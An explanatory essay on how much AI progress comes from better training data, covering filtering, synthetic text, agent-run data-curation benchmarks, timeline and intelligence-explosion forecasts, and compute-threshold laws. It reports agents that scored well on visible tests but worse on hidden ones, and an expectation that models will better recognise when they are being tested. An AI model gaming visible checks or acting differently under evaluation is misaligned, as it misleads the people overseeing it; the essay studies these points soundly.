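The value of ten for the best page is invented, but any fixed maximum gives the same pattern. In this example, a developer who already keeps the best tenth of pages can gain only another 1.5×, about what Patel and Han measured for a single year. Even that figure rests on assumptions that favor filtering: that the filter makes no mistakes, that the thousandth page on a topic is as useful as the first, and that repeating text does not make it less useful.

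Some public datasets may already be about as good as they can get. In *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained identical 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens from several datasets. The model trained on UltraFineWeb, the newest dataset in Patel and Han's experiment, averaged 36.3 on 18 benchmarks. Those trained on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, both from a year earlier, averaged 36.5 and 42.4 respectively. On these tests, a further year of work on filters brought no improvement. Several of the tests are medical, though, and a different set might have favoured the newer data.

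### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate discounts low-quality text and allows for training on the rest several times. They expected the largest training sets to reach the size of this stock between 2026 and 2032.

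A rough update gives similar dates. If training compute grows fivefold a year and developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. Starting from 41 trillion tokens, training runs would reach 100 trillion in about one year, 300 trillion in two and a half, and 1,000 trillion in four. A tenfold uncertainty about the stock therefore changes the estimated date by only three years.

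Overtraining brings the date closer. Patel and Han write that frontier models train on up to 100 times the number of tokens per parameter given by Chinchilla's rule. At that ratio, a run with today's largest budget would take about 410 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate of the stock. Published token counts are far lower; DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, trained on 33 trillion.

People also keep adding text to the internet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the internet's growth since 2018 has improved pretraining data much less than better scraping and curation have (interview, Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*).

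Running out of new text would mainly stop the growth in training tokens, which counts as scale rather than better data, and push developers to loosen their filters. But it would also increase the value of any method that gets more out of each page.

### Rewriting the same pages

Filters keep or discard whole pages, but a language model can also repair them. Mi and colleagues started with 672 billion tokens of academic web text in mathematics, computing, medicine and other sciences. For each of eight categories, one model listed the faults in a sample of pages, another wrote cleaning instructions, a third carried them out, and a fourth rated the results from 1 to 10. After 30 rounds of revision, the best instructions produced a cleaned dataset of 504 billion tokens.

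A model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1 on the 18 benchmarks, 4 points more than one trained on the same text before cleaning. Almost half of that gain came from two tests, MMLU and a set of medical exam questions. The lead over DCLM-Baseline was only 1.7 points, and the choice of academic subjects could account for it. Cleaning also took more compute than training one of the 3-billion-parameter models, which took 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The cleaning model, gpt-oss-120b, uses about 5 billion parameters per token, so reading the old text and writing the new took at least 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. That much compute is justified only if developers reuse the dataset or train much larger models on it.

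*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of how synthetic text scales. It trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

| Training text | Result |
|---|---|
| Rephrased web pages only | No faster than ordinary web pages |
| One third rephrased, two thirds ordinary | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, at the larger data budgets |
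| Synthetic textbooks only | Higher loss on many kinds of text, especially with small data budgets |

These savings exclude the compute used for rewriting. Rewriting with an 8-billion-parameter model would add about 60% to the compute needed to train a 3-billion-parameter model on the mixture. The savings would still be large, at a factor of about 3 to 6.

Two other findings suggest that rephrasing may be another one-off gain. Using models larger than about 8 billion parameters to rephrase text didn't reliably produce better training data, so each new generation of models won't necessarily rephrase the web more usefully than the last. The best share of rephrased text in the training mixture also settled at around 30%. If two thirds of the mixture must be ordinary text, 300 trillion tokens of ordinary text are enough for a training set of 450 trillion. At the growth rate above, that would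 delay running out of text by about six months. The best share of rephrased text could be higher when the alternative is to repeat ordinary text many times.

### What model collapse does and doesn't show

Some researchers expect synthetic text to make models worse, not just stop improving them. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. Each model predicted real articles less well than the last, and unusual content disappeared first. When they kept 10% of the original articles in every generation's training data, the damage was minor.

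Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) explained why keeping old data helps in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They analysed linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, where the mathematics has an exact solution. Let e be the error of the first model. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the error after n generations is

n × e

If each generation's output joins a growing pile that includes the original data, the error is at most

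e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65e. Each new batch is a smaller part of the pile, so its mistakes matter less. After ten generations, replacing the data makes the error ten times larger, while accumulating it makes the error at most 1.55 times larger. Experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

Developers don't delete the human-written web when they add synthetic text, so collapse of the first kind is unlikely. But this only limits the damage. It doesn't show that synthetic text helps, and the error in the second formula still rises. To improve a model, synthetic text must contain information the model lacked. Programs that check answers can supply this in mathematics and coding, but not for most essays. In the 2025 scaling study, rephrased text caused no visible harm, but after only one generation, mixtures containing synthetic textbooks showed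 some of the damage that collapse theory predicts.

### New kinds of data

Better models also produce new kinds of training data, such as the traces that coding agents leave as they read files, run commands and edit programs. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) trained small models from scratch on only such traces. A model with 905 million parameters, not counting those that represent its vocabulary, solved 34 of 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. One with 22.8 million solved 3. Chai used no teacher model during training, but other AI systems produced the traces, so the result is partly distillation.

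Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *AutoDataBench*. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter coding model on another 5 billion tokens each. For one version, 1.6% of those tokens were traces of AI agents trying to improve datasets. Both versions then had identical training on example conversations. The version trained on traces did better on all five measures. Its score for repairing software in several programming languages was 33.3%, compared with 27.7% for the other version, a difference of 17 tasks out of 300. The other gains were between 0.5 and 2.1 points. Some of this improvement could be chance, since each version was trained only once, but it is large for 8 million distinct tokens of traces.

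Experts are a more expensive source of new data. In the interview, Patel argues that they have been central to recent progress, because without them a developer in 2022 would have found it very hard to make GPT-3.5 a good programmer. He cites a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. Greenblatt replies that labs spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel compares data to oil, which is a small part of the economy that the rest can't do without.

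Patel's analogy is fair, since a small budget can buy something essential, but Greenblatt doubts that doubling the budget again would achieve much. He thinks removing the last two doublings of expert data would make little difference to AI research ability. He attributes the improvement in environments since 2024 mainly to developers knowing better which ones to build and using AI systems to build them. If so, the supply of experts limits progress less than Patel fears.

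### Can AI agents do the research?

Greenblatt also argues that the improvement from OpenWebText to FineWeb was "an algorithmic improvement of the sort that you can study with some GPUs". A researcher can test a filter by training a small model on the filtered data and measuring the model's performance, without an expert writing anything. AI agents can repeat this test many times, so automated research might speed up gains from data.

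Agents have already beaten a human recipe in at least one such test. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents a one-billion-parameter model, about 700 billion tokens of public data and 12 hours on four chips. Each agent prepared the model for a fixed round of reinforcement learning. The researchers then tested the model on mathematics, programming and science questions the agent hadn't seen.

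| How the model was prepared | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5's choices | 0.319 |
| A published human-designed mixture | 0.175 |
| Equal amounts of all 15 datasets | 0.117 |
| No preparation | 0.095 |

Opus 5.5 took 97% of its tokens from step-by-step reasoning datasets, while the human mixture took over half from raw web pages and code. Opus 5.5 also trained the model to finish its reasoning within the length limit and to answer in the expected format, which explains much of the gain. Because agents could change the training method too, the result doesn't measure data selection alone. Only two other agents scored above the human mixture, neither by a statistically significant margin, and five scored below a mixture of equal amounts of everything. No model scored above chance on the science questions.

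One objection is that agents may be reusing methods they already know. Zhou and colleagues blocked internet access, but a model can remember published methods from its training, and training on worked reasoning is a familiar one. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, studied how agents choose 10,000 examples from 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. Within ten attempts, the best agents matched or slightly beat published selection methods. But they mostly adjusted the proportions of different sources and seldom tried a new kind of strategy. In one session, only two of ten attempts used one.

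The agents did best when Kang and colleagues required them to cite a published method and adapt it. One agent then combined two known ideas. It favoured examples that were hard for the model and removed those that looked like noise, and it beat published methods with a tenth of their data. So the objection is largely right about where the ideas come from. Reused ideas can still produce new gains while untried combinations remain. Average scores kept rising up to 50 attempts. Once the useful combinations run out, agents would have to invent their own methods, and these experiments offer little evidence that they can.

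Agents also depend heavily on being able to run experiments. *DataSense-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) let agents inspect 10,000 records of work at a computer terminal and choose 1,000 for training, but didn't let them train a model to check their choice. Across ten agents, the results ranged from 0.6 points worse than random selection to 1.0 point better. In AutoDataBench, where agents could train and test up to 20 times, 61 of 63 runs improved on their first dataset. However, *RSIBench-Data* (2026) found that agents don't consistently turn more feedback into better strategies.

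Feedback can also mislead agents. One AutoDataBench task was to train a model that finds relevant documents. All seven AI models beat a random choice of data on the tests whose scores they could see, but did worse than random on the hidden tests. The highest scorer on the visible tests scored lowest on the hidden ones. A human-designed dataset improved scores on both sets of tests.

Greenblatt's argument is therefore strongest where small experiments predict the results of large ones. Such prediction is hard in pretraining. Mi and colleagues estimate that properly testing a single cleaning strategy takes thousands of GPU-hours, because differences may appear only after hundreds of billions of tokens. They had a model rate samples of the text instead. Agents can run more of these quick tests than people can, but the filter that performs best in a small test may be too strict for a large run.

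### Telling a ceiling from a trend

The overall pace of AI progress won't settle the question, since it mixes data with everything else. More specific experiments could.

| Experiment | Result if gains are running out | Result if they are continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Apply each year's best filter to the same old web crawl | The yearly multiplier falls towards 1 | It stays near 1.5 |
| Rewrite the same pages with each year's best model, counting the compute | Newer rewrites train no better models | Each generation's rewrites save more than they cost |
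| Compare today's post-training methods and few experts with 2024 methods and many experts, as Greenblatt suggests | The version with many experts wins, so gains depend on buying more human work | The version with today's methods wins |
| Test datasets made by agents on tasks they never saw | Gains disappear | Gains carry over |

The experiment with an old crawl would be the easiest to start, because DataComp-LM's raw pool is public. Researchers would need to run it at several model sizes. If the yearly multiplier fell only for large models, filters would still be getting better at removing junk, but only junk that large models can already tolerate.

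## What data gains imply for forecasts

If gains from data slow, forecasts that extend today's rate of efficiency growth will give dates that are too early. As long as developers keep buying chips, the error is probably only months. But some researchers expect AI to speed up its own development without any new chips, and in that case whether progress accelerates at all could depend on how much data contributes.

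### From a growth rate to a date

Many forecasters estimate how much effective compute a milestone needs, multiply the growth of training compute by the growth of efficiency, and find the year when the product reaches that amount.

Forecasters set the requirement in different ways. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra based it on the compute needed to train something like a human brain, which gave a median date of 2050. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases it on the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

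Forecasts depend heavily on the growth rates they assume. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to AI Futures Project, updating the model for faster growth in compute and efficiency moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Suppose a milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and training compute grows fivefold a year. The table shows what happens if data gains stop after one year and everything else continues. The first row uses the product of the separate rates for data and recipes from *pretraining progress is mostly data*. The last row assumes data supplies two thirds, on a log scale, of a tenfold gain.

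| Efficiency growth per year | Part due to data | Years to milestone if data gains continue | Years if they stop | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.87× | 1.51× | 4.1 | 4.8 | 8 months |
| 3× | 1.51× | 3.4 | 3.8 | 5 months |
| 10× | 4.6× | 2.4 | 3.2 | 10 months |

The general formula is

delay = time remaining when data gains stop × log(data growth) / log(all other growth)

The delay is short because most of the forecast progress comes from growth in compute. If compute stopped growing after a year instead, the milestone in the first row would be 12 years away. Losing the data gains would then also cause a much longer delay. With compute fixed, efficiency in the first row doubles every 13 months with the data gains and every 39 months without them.

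### Models without a data input

None of the main forecasting models treats data as a separate input. The key input to *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, is effective compute. According to AI Futures Project, GATE and the Full Takeoff Model both turn research effort into software efficiency, then multiply it by training compute. AI Futures Project's own model implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its creators, adjusted for this by hand in December 2025, when he moved his median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because of possible data bottlenecks and partly because the model might contain mistakes.

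Adding data to a model could change what it implies about the present. After studying Anthropic for three months, METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster researchers must be working to produce this speedup. Because training compute also contributes to progress, doubling the overall rate requires compute multipliers to grow about two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments are about equally important in finding those multipliers. If only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that two- to threefold increase, or 4 to 9 times.

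If human-made data is a third, equally important input and AI doesn't speed up its supply, labour would have to speed up by the cube of the overall speedup, or 8 to 27 times. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their speedup at about 12 times. Cotra's own estimate is about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The staff's figure is therefore compatible with either model.

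### When research feeds on itself

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and make themselves more efficient. The same chips can then do more research, which makes the systems more efficient again. This loop speeds up or dies out depending on r, the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

Suppose AI systems have just doubled their efficiency, so the same chips do twice as much research each month. To double efficiency again, they must multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

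| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | If the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 6, 12, 24, 48 months |
| 1 | 1× | 6, 6, 6, 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71× | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 months |

Above 1, progress accelerates until something outside the model stops it, such as a physical limit on efficiency. Below 1, it slows down.

A common way to estimate r, as Davidson explains, is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives figures for an AI lab whose compute grows at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year (3.7×) and whose research labour grows at 0.85 (2.3×). With a weight of two thirds on compute, inputs grow at about 1.15. Efficiency grows at 1.1 (3×), so r is about 0.96. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead, r would be about 2.

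But automation adds researchers but not chips. If labour has a weight of only one third, the returns to labour alone are a third as large, about 0.3 or 0.7, and both are below the threshold. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because more efficient training also reduces the compute that experiments need.

### Gains that came from larger runs

The estimate of r also assumes that research effort produced all the efficiency gains. Some of them came from larger training runs, where certain methods help more than they do at small scale. Crediting those gains to research overestimates r for a world in which compute stays fixed.

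Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses extrapolations by Gundlach and colleagues to show how large the error could be. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold at the compute budgets developers used, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time rises from about 7 months to 13, so r would fall by about half. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which can't be repeated. However, Forethought points out that larger runs might also let researchers find kinds of algorithm that nobody could have found at today's scale. If an explosion began with much more compute than today's, there might therefore be more left to discover.

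Anson Ho weighed these corrections in his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Many estimates of r assumed that efficiency grows 3× a year. Raising that to Ho's best guess of 10× makes an explosion look more likely, but allowing for gains from larger runs makes it look less likely. Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, though he didn't rule it out. He gave about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year of automating AI research. Researchers might find innovations that help greatly without more compute, but he suspects these are hard to find, or people would have found them already.

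Davidson argued in November 2026 that the correction for larger runs is probably small, because of how AI companies are likely to measure their progress. His invented example is a mixture-of-experts design that gives a 1.1× gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× at 10²⁵. If the gain rises smoothly between those points, a company that triples its training compute every year and adopts the design at 10²² FLOP would get a 1.84× gain at adoption.

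| When the company compares the new design with the old one | Measured gain | Overstatement on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, at the same compute | 1.84× | None |
| After four months | 1.92× | 7% |
| After a year | 2.09× | 20% |
| After about six years, at 10²⁵ FLOP | 4× | 127% |

After each comparison, the company's current methods become the new baseline. Both sides of the next comparison then use the design, so its growing advantage no longer counts as new progress. A company that measures every few months should therefore overstate progress only slightly.

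The logic is sound, but it depends on Davidson's guess about what companies do in private. It also doesn't fix estimates of r that use public figures, since studies of past models often compare methods from many years apart. In September, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) had suggested that progress might be half as fast with training compute fixed, and that this slowdown could very plausibly block an intelligence explosion.

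### Data as a way around the bottleneck

Better data could get around this problem, because a developer can improve a dataset without making the training run larger. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho suggests that building better environments for reinforcement learning might be enough for an explosion, though he notes that data improvements may also work better at larger scales. Greenblatt argues that AI agents could do much of the filtering work.

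But automated researchers would eventually need better data than people can supply. Forethought calls this limit the human-quality ceiling. So far, developers have mostly found good text that already existed or paid skilled people to demonstrate what they know. For example, OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they will have to produce better examples themselves. That is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but it takes more reasoning and compute.

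New discoveries create another problem because there is little training data about them. Today's models learned about transformers from millions of articles, discussions and programs. If an AI system invented a replacement, none of that would exist for the new design, and a few papers by the inventor wouldn't make up for it. The system might be worse at working with its own invention than with transformers until it could learn from fewer examples.

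Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make each step harder by about the same amount. With r at 2, doublings that would have taken 6, 4.2 and 3 months might take 9, 6.4 and 4.5 months. Data quality has been approaching the human ceiling in many fields, and if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect may be small. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

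The argument works for an obstacle of constant size, but not for a source of gains that runs out. Suppose r is 2 because efficiency grows tenfold a year, and that data accounts for two thirds of that growth on a log scale. If the data gains ended and nothing replaced them, r would fall to about 0.7. Each doubling would then take 1.4 times as long as the last, so the explosion would end. Researchers who had worked on data could switch to algorithms, so r would probably fall less than this. Still, the share of past progress that came from data matters far more here than in a forecast with growing compute.

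### Experts and real-world feedback

How soon data gains run out could depend on the supply of human experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading AI developers, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that human expertise heavily limits the work. One of the company's projects trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and it can hire only a limited number of top specialists. He warned that going too fast produces "slop".

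In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, questions the common assumption that superintelligence in every field would soon follow the automation of AI research. He thinks much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Even AI research includes skills that people learn mainly through experience, such as choosing experiments and running enormous computing clusters. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to learn from it would fail. Many delays like this could add several years.

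Forethought replies that automated researchers would first invent a learning method that needs far fewer examples. The same learning algorithm can master both chess and Go, though a program trained on chess can't play Go. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI system would have more than 300 years of experience from each to learn from. But the comparison with games has limits. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours because it could play against itself very quickly, whereas self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. AI research lies somewhere in between, because a lab can test ideas on its own computers but large training runs take time.

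In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge writes that the need for so many expert demonstrations and hand-built environments made him expect slightly longer timelines. He takes this as a sign that current systems lack some core learning ability that a truly general AI would need. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and he doubts it would suddenly lead to superintelligence. His argument for longer timelines would be weaker if AI systems could build the environments themselves.

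Evidence since Millidge wrote in August 2025 favours shorter timelines. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. After METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI system able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Transformer lists Dwarkesh Patel among those who thought AI would need vast amounts of expert data in every field, but in November 2026 Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected superintelligence by 2030.

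If these forecasts are right, a data shortage could cause less delay, because it would have less time to slow progress. The forecasts don't show that data is plentiful. METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, where feedback is easiest to get, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about the causes. Anthropic's AI systems may have sped up work on algorithms, the production of training data, or both.

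## What data gains imply for compute thresholds

Legislators also use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. Forecasters can multiply compute by an estimate of efficiency, but legal thresholds are based only on the number of training operations. If better data lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute, a model can fall below a threshold without being any safer.

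### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to enforce that threshold. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

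| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Duties of every developer above it | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | As in California, but report within 72 hours |
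| Extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | None | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | As in California, plus file a disclosure statement and help pay for the regulator |

The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large pretraining run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

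### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes C FLOP today will take C/gᵗ after t years. The requirement falls tenfold in

log 10 / log g

years. EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, so we can also estimate how much compute would buy the same ability three years later.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed now to match 10²⁵ in December 2023 |
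|---|---|---|
| 1.51× (data alone, from Patel and Han) | 5.6 years | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× (all sources) | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 10× (all sources) | 1 year | 10²² |

The figure in the last row is a tenth of the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. Better data alone would have weakened the threshold much less. But Patel and Han measured their 1.51× figure in tiny models and left out synthetic and expert-written data, so the true figure for large models could be higher or lower.

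Pretraining DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Magic reported matching the model on research papers and code with roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, though better data was only one of Magic's changes. A regulator who cared about those subjects would want to treat the two models alike, but only DeepSeek's is near the threshold.

The largest developers don't use better data to stay below the thresholds. Their biggest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American ones. When a leading company gets better data, it usually uses the same compute or more and trains a better model. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a developer who stayed just under 10²⁶ FLOP could match today's largest runs in about a year and a half. If the leaders' compute keeps growing fivefold a year,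 they would by then be using 11 times as much as they do now.

Compute thresholds are therefore a good way to identify frontier models but a poor way to identify models above a fixed level of danger. No adjustment would serve both purposes, because legislators would have to raise the threshold about fivefold each year to cover only the frontier, but lower it threefold each year, at the middle rate in the table, to cover every model above some fixed ability.

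For now, officials mostly target the most advanced AI models. The European Commission defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and expects that level to rise over time. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, how to update the state's definition of a frontier model so that it covers models at the frontier. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model comes out. California's legislators also wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

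The Commission can still designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. But it has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a low-compute copy of a dangerous but outdated model might not qualify.

### Which compute counts

The erosion would be slower if developers had to count all the compute behind their data. The Commission's general rule is that they should count everything that contributes to a model's capabilities, but its examples leave out a lot.

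| Use of compute | Does it count in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and post-training the model | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which grades answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Research that leads to more efficient training | No |
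| Filtering human-written text | Not listed, but the general rule suggests yes |

Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a student model with 50 billion parameters. Training the student takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the text takes 2 × 10²⁴, so the total is 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer makes the text public, only the student's 3 × 10²⁴ counts. If the teacher instead generates 100 trillion tokens and the developer trains the student on the best tenth, the total is 2.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The compute used to train the teacher never counts toward the student's total, however large it is.

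Counting discarded samples is sensible, because selecting the best of many attempts is one way to turn compute into better data. But counting them may be hard to enforce when the teacher model belongs to another company. The student's developer needs the teacher's parameter count to estimate the compute, and companies such as OpenAI keep that secret. The Commission nevertheless expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

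Leaving filtering off the list matters less. A classifier with 100 million parameters could process all 240 trillion tokens of DataComp-LM's raw pool with about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.5% of the EU threshold. The compute becomes significant if developers use language models as filters. A model with 8 billion parameters would need almost 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to process the same pool, or almost 40% of the threshold.

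California and New York count compute from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Neither state's definition mentions synthetic data. A developer could therefore plausibly report 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the EU and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to California for the student model in the last example.

### The argument over a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Compute suits this because it correlates with ability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and they don't think regulators should use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. They also expect regulators to update the thresholds and add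 other measures over time.

These practical advantages matter to lawmakers. When California's Department of Technology recommends a new definition, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether others can verify it. A measure of data quality would meet neither criterion, because a lab has to train models to find out how good its data is, and nobody outside the lab can inspect the dataset.

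Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that current compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker considers the relationship between compute and risk too uncertain and too quick to change, partly because of better data. Hooker points to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B. Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute to train, if training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

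Hooker's example supports the criticism but doesn't refute the defence. Neither model comes close to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a first filter can tolerate errors among models that nobody considers dangerous. The criticism will become much stronger if models below the threshold gain abilities that regulators do worry about. Hooker suggests, among other options, a threshold that moves with the distribution of models, such as one that covers a top percentile each year. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But the threshold would rise as compute budgets grew, so it would miss more of the models that better data makes possible with little compute.

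*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that many governments wrote their rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce more capable AI, while companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. The laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning toward their thresholds, but Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning training added less than 20% to GPT-4o's compute. An increase of that size would rarely push a model over a threshold.

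### Effective compute and capability tests

A regulator or company could instead use a measure that changes when data improves.

| Trigger | Effect of data that halves the compute needed | When the result is available |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None | Before training |
| Effective compute | The same as doubling compute | Before training, as a forecast |
| Capability tests | Higher scores, if the tests cover what improved | Mostly after training |
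| Held-out loss | Lower loss, if the data helps on the chosen text | During pretraining |

Several companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their own models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of the same year used a twofold increase, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. All three have since revised these policies.

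If training compute grows fivefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about ten months. Adding a 1.51× yearly gain from data shortens this to about eight months. But the size of a data gain depends on the test. Apple's selected pages gave a 10.4× gain on school science but only 1.8× on pronouns, so they would trigger new safety tests by the first measure but not the second. A company that wanted to delay its safety tests could choose the pronoun test. Outsiders can estimate raw compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, but they would need the company's private scaling curves to check the size of a data gain.

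Capability tests don't require converting data gains into compute, and they can detect differences that compute thresholds miss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removing medical tokens made learning about medicine over 7,000 times less efficient for the largest models. If the same were true of dangerous biology in a 10²⁶ FLOP run, the filtered model would be about as capable in that area as an unfiltered model trained with 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. A compute threshold set between those two amounts would apply only to the filtered model.

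The drawback is that testing usually happens after the developer has trained the model. Tests can also miss abilities, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them. Regulators can combine the two approaches by using compute to decide who has to run the tests, which is roughly what the EU does.

The EU's rules treat data quality unevenly, though. A developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the European Commission strongly advises it to include details of data curation. Poor data can therefore help exempt a model from the stricter rules. A developer just below the threshold has no matching duty to notify the Commission that its data is unusually good.

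### A shared limit on loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in November 2026, he proposed that developers agree on common limits based on held-out loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code. OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8, and they would reach 0.68 within about nine months at the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted for 2026.

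Better data and extra compute count equally toward a loss limit. If a new dataset makes training three times more efficient, the developer reaches the limit with a third of the compute, so better data doesn't weaken the limit as it would a compute threshold. According to one reaction that Mowshowitz collected, loss is a much better basis for limits than compute because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

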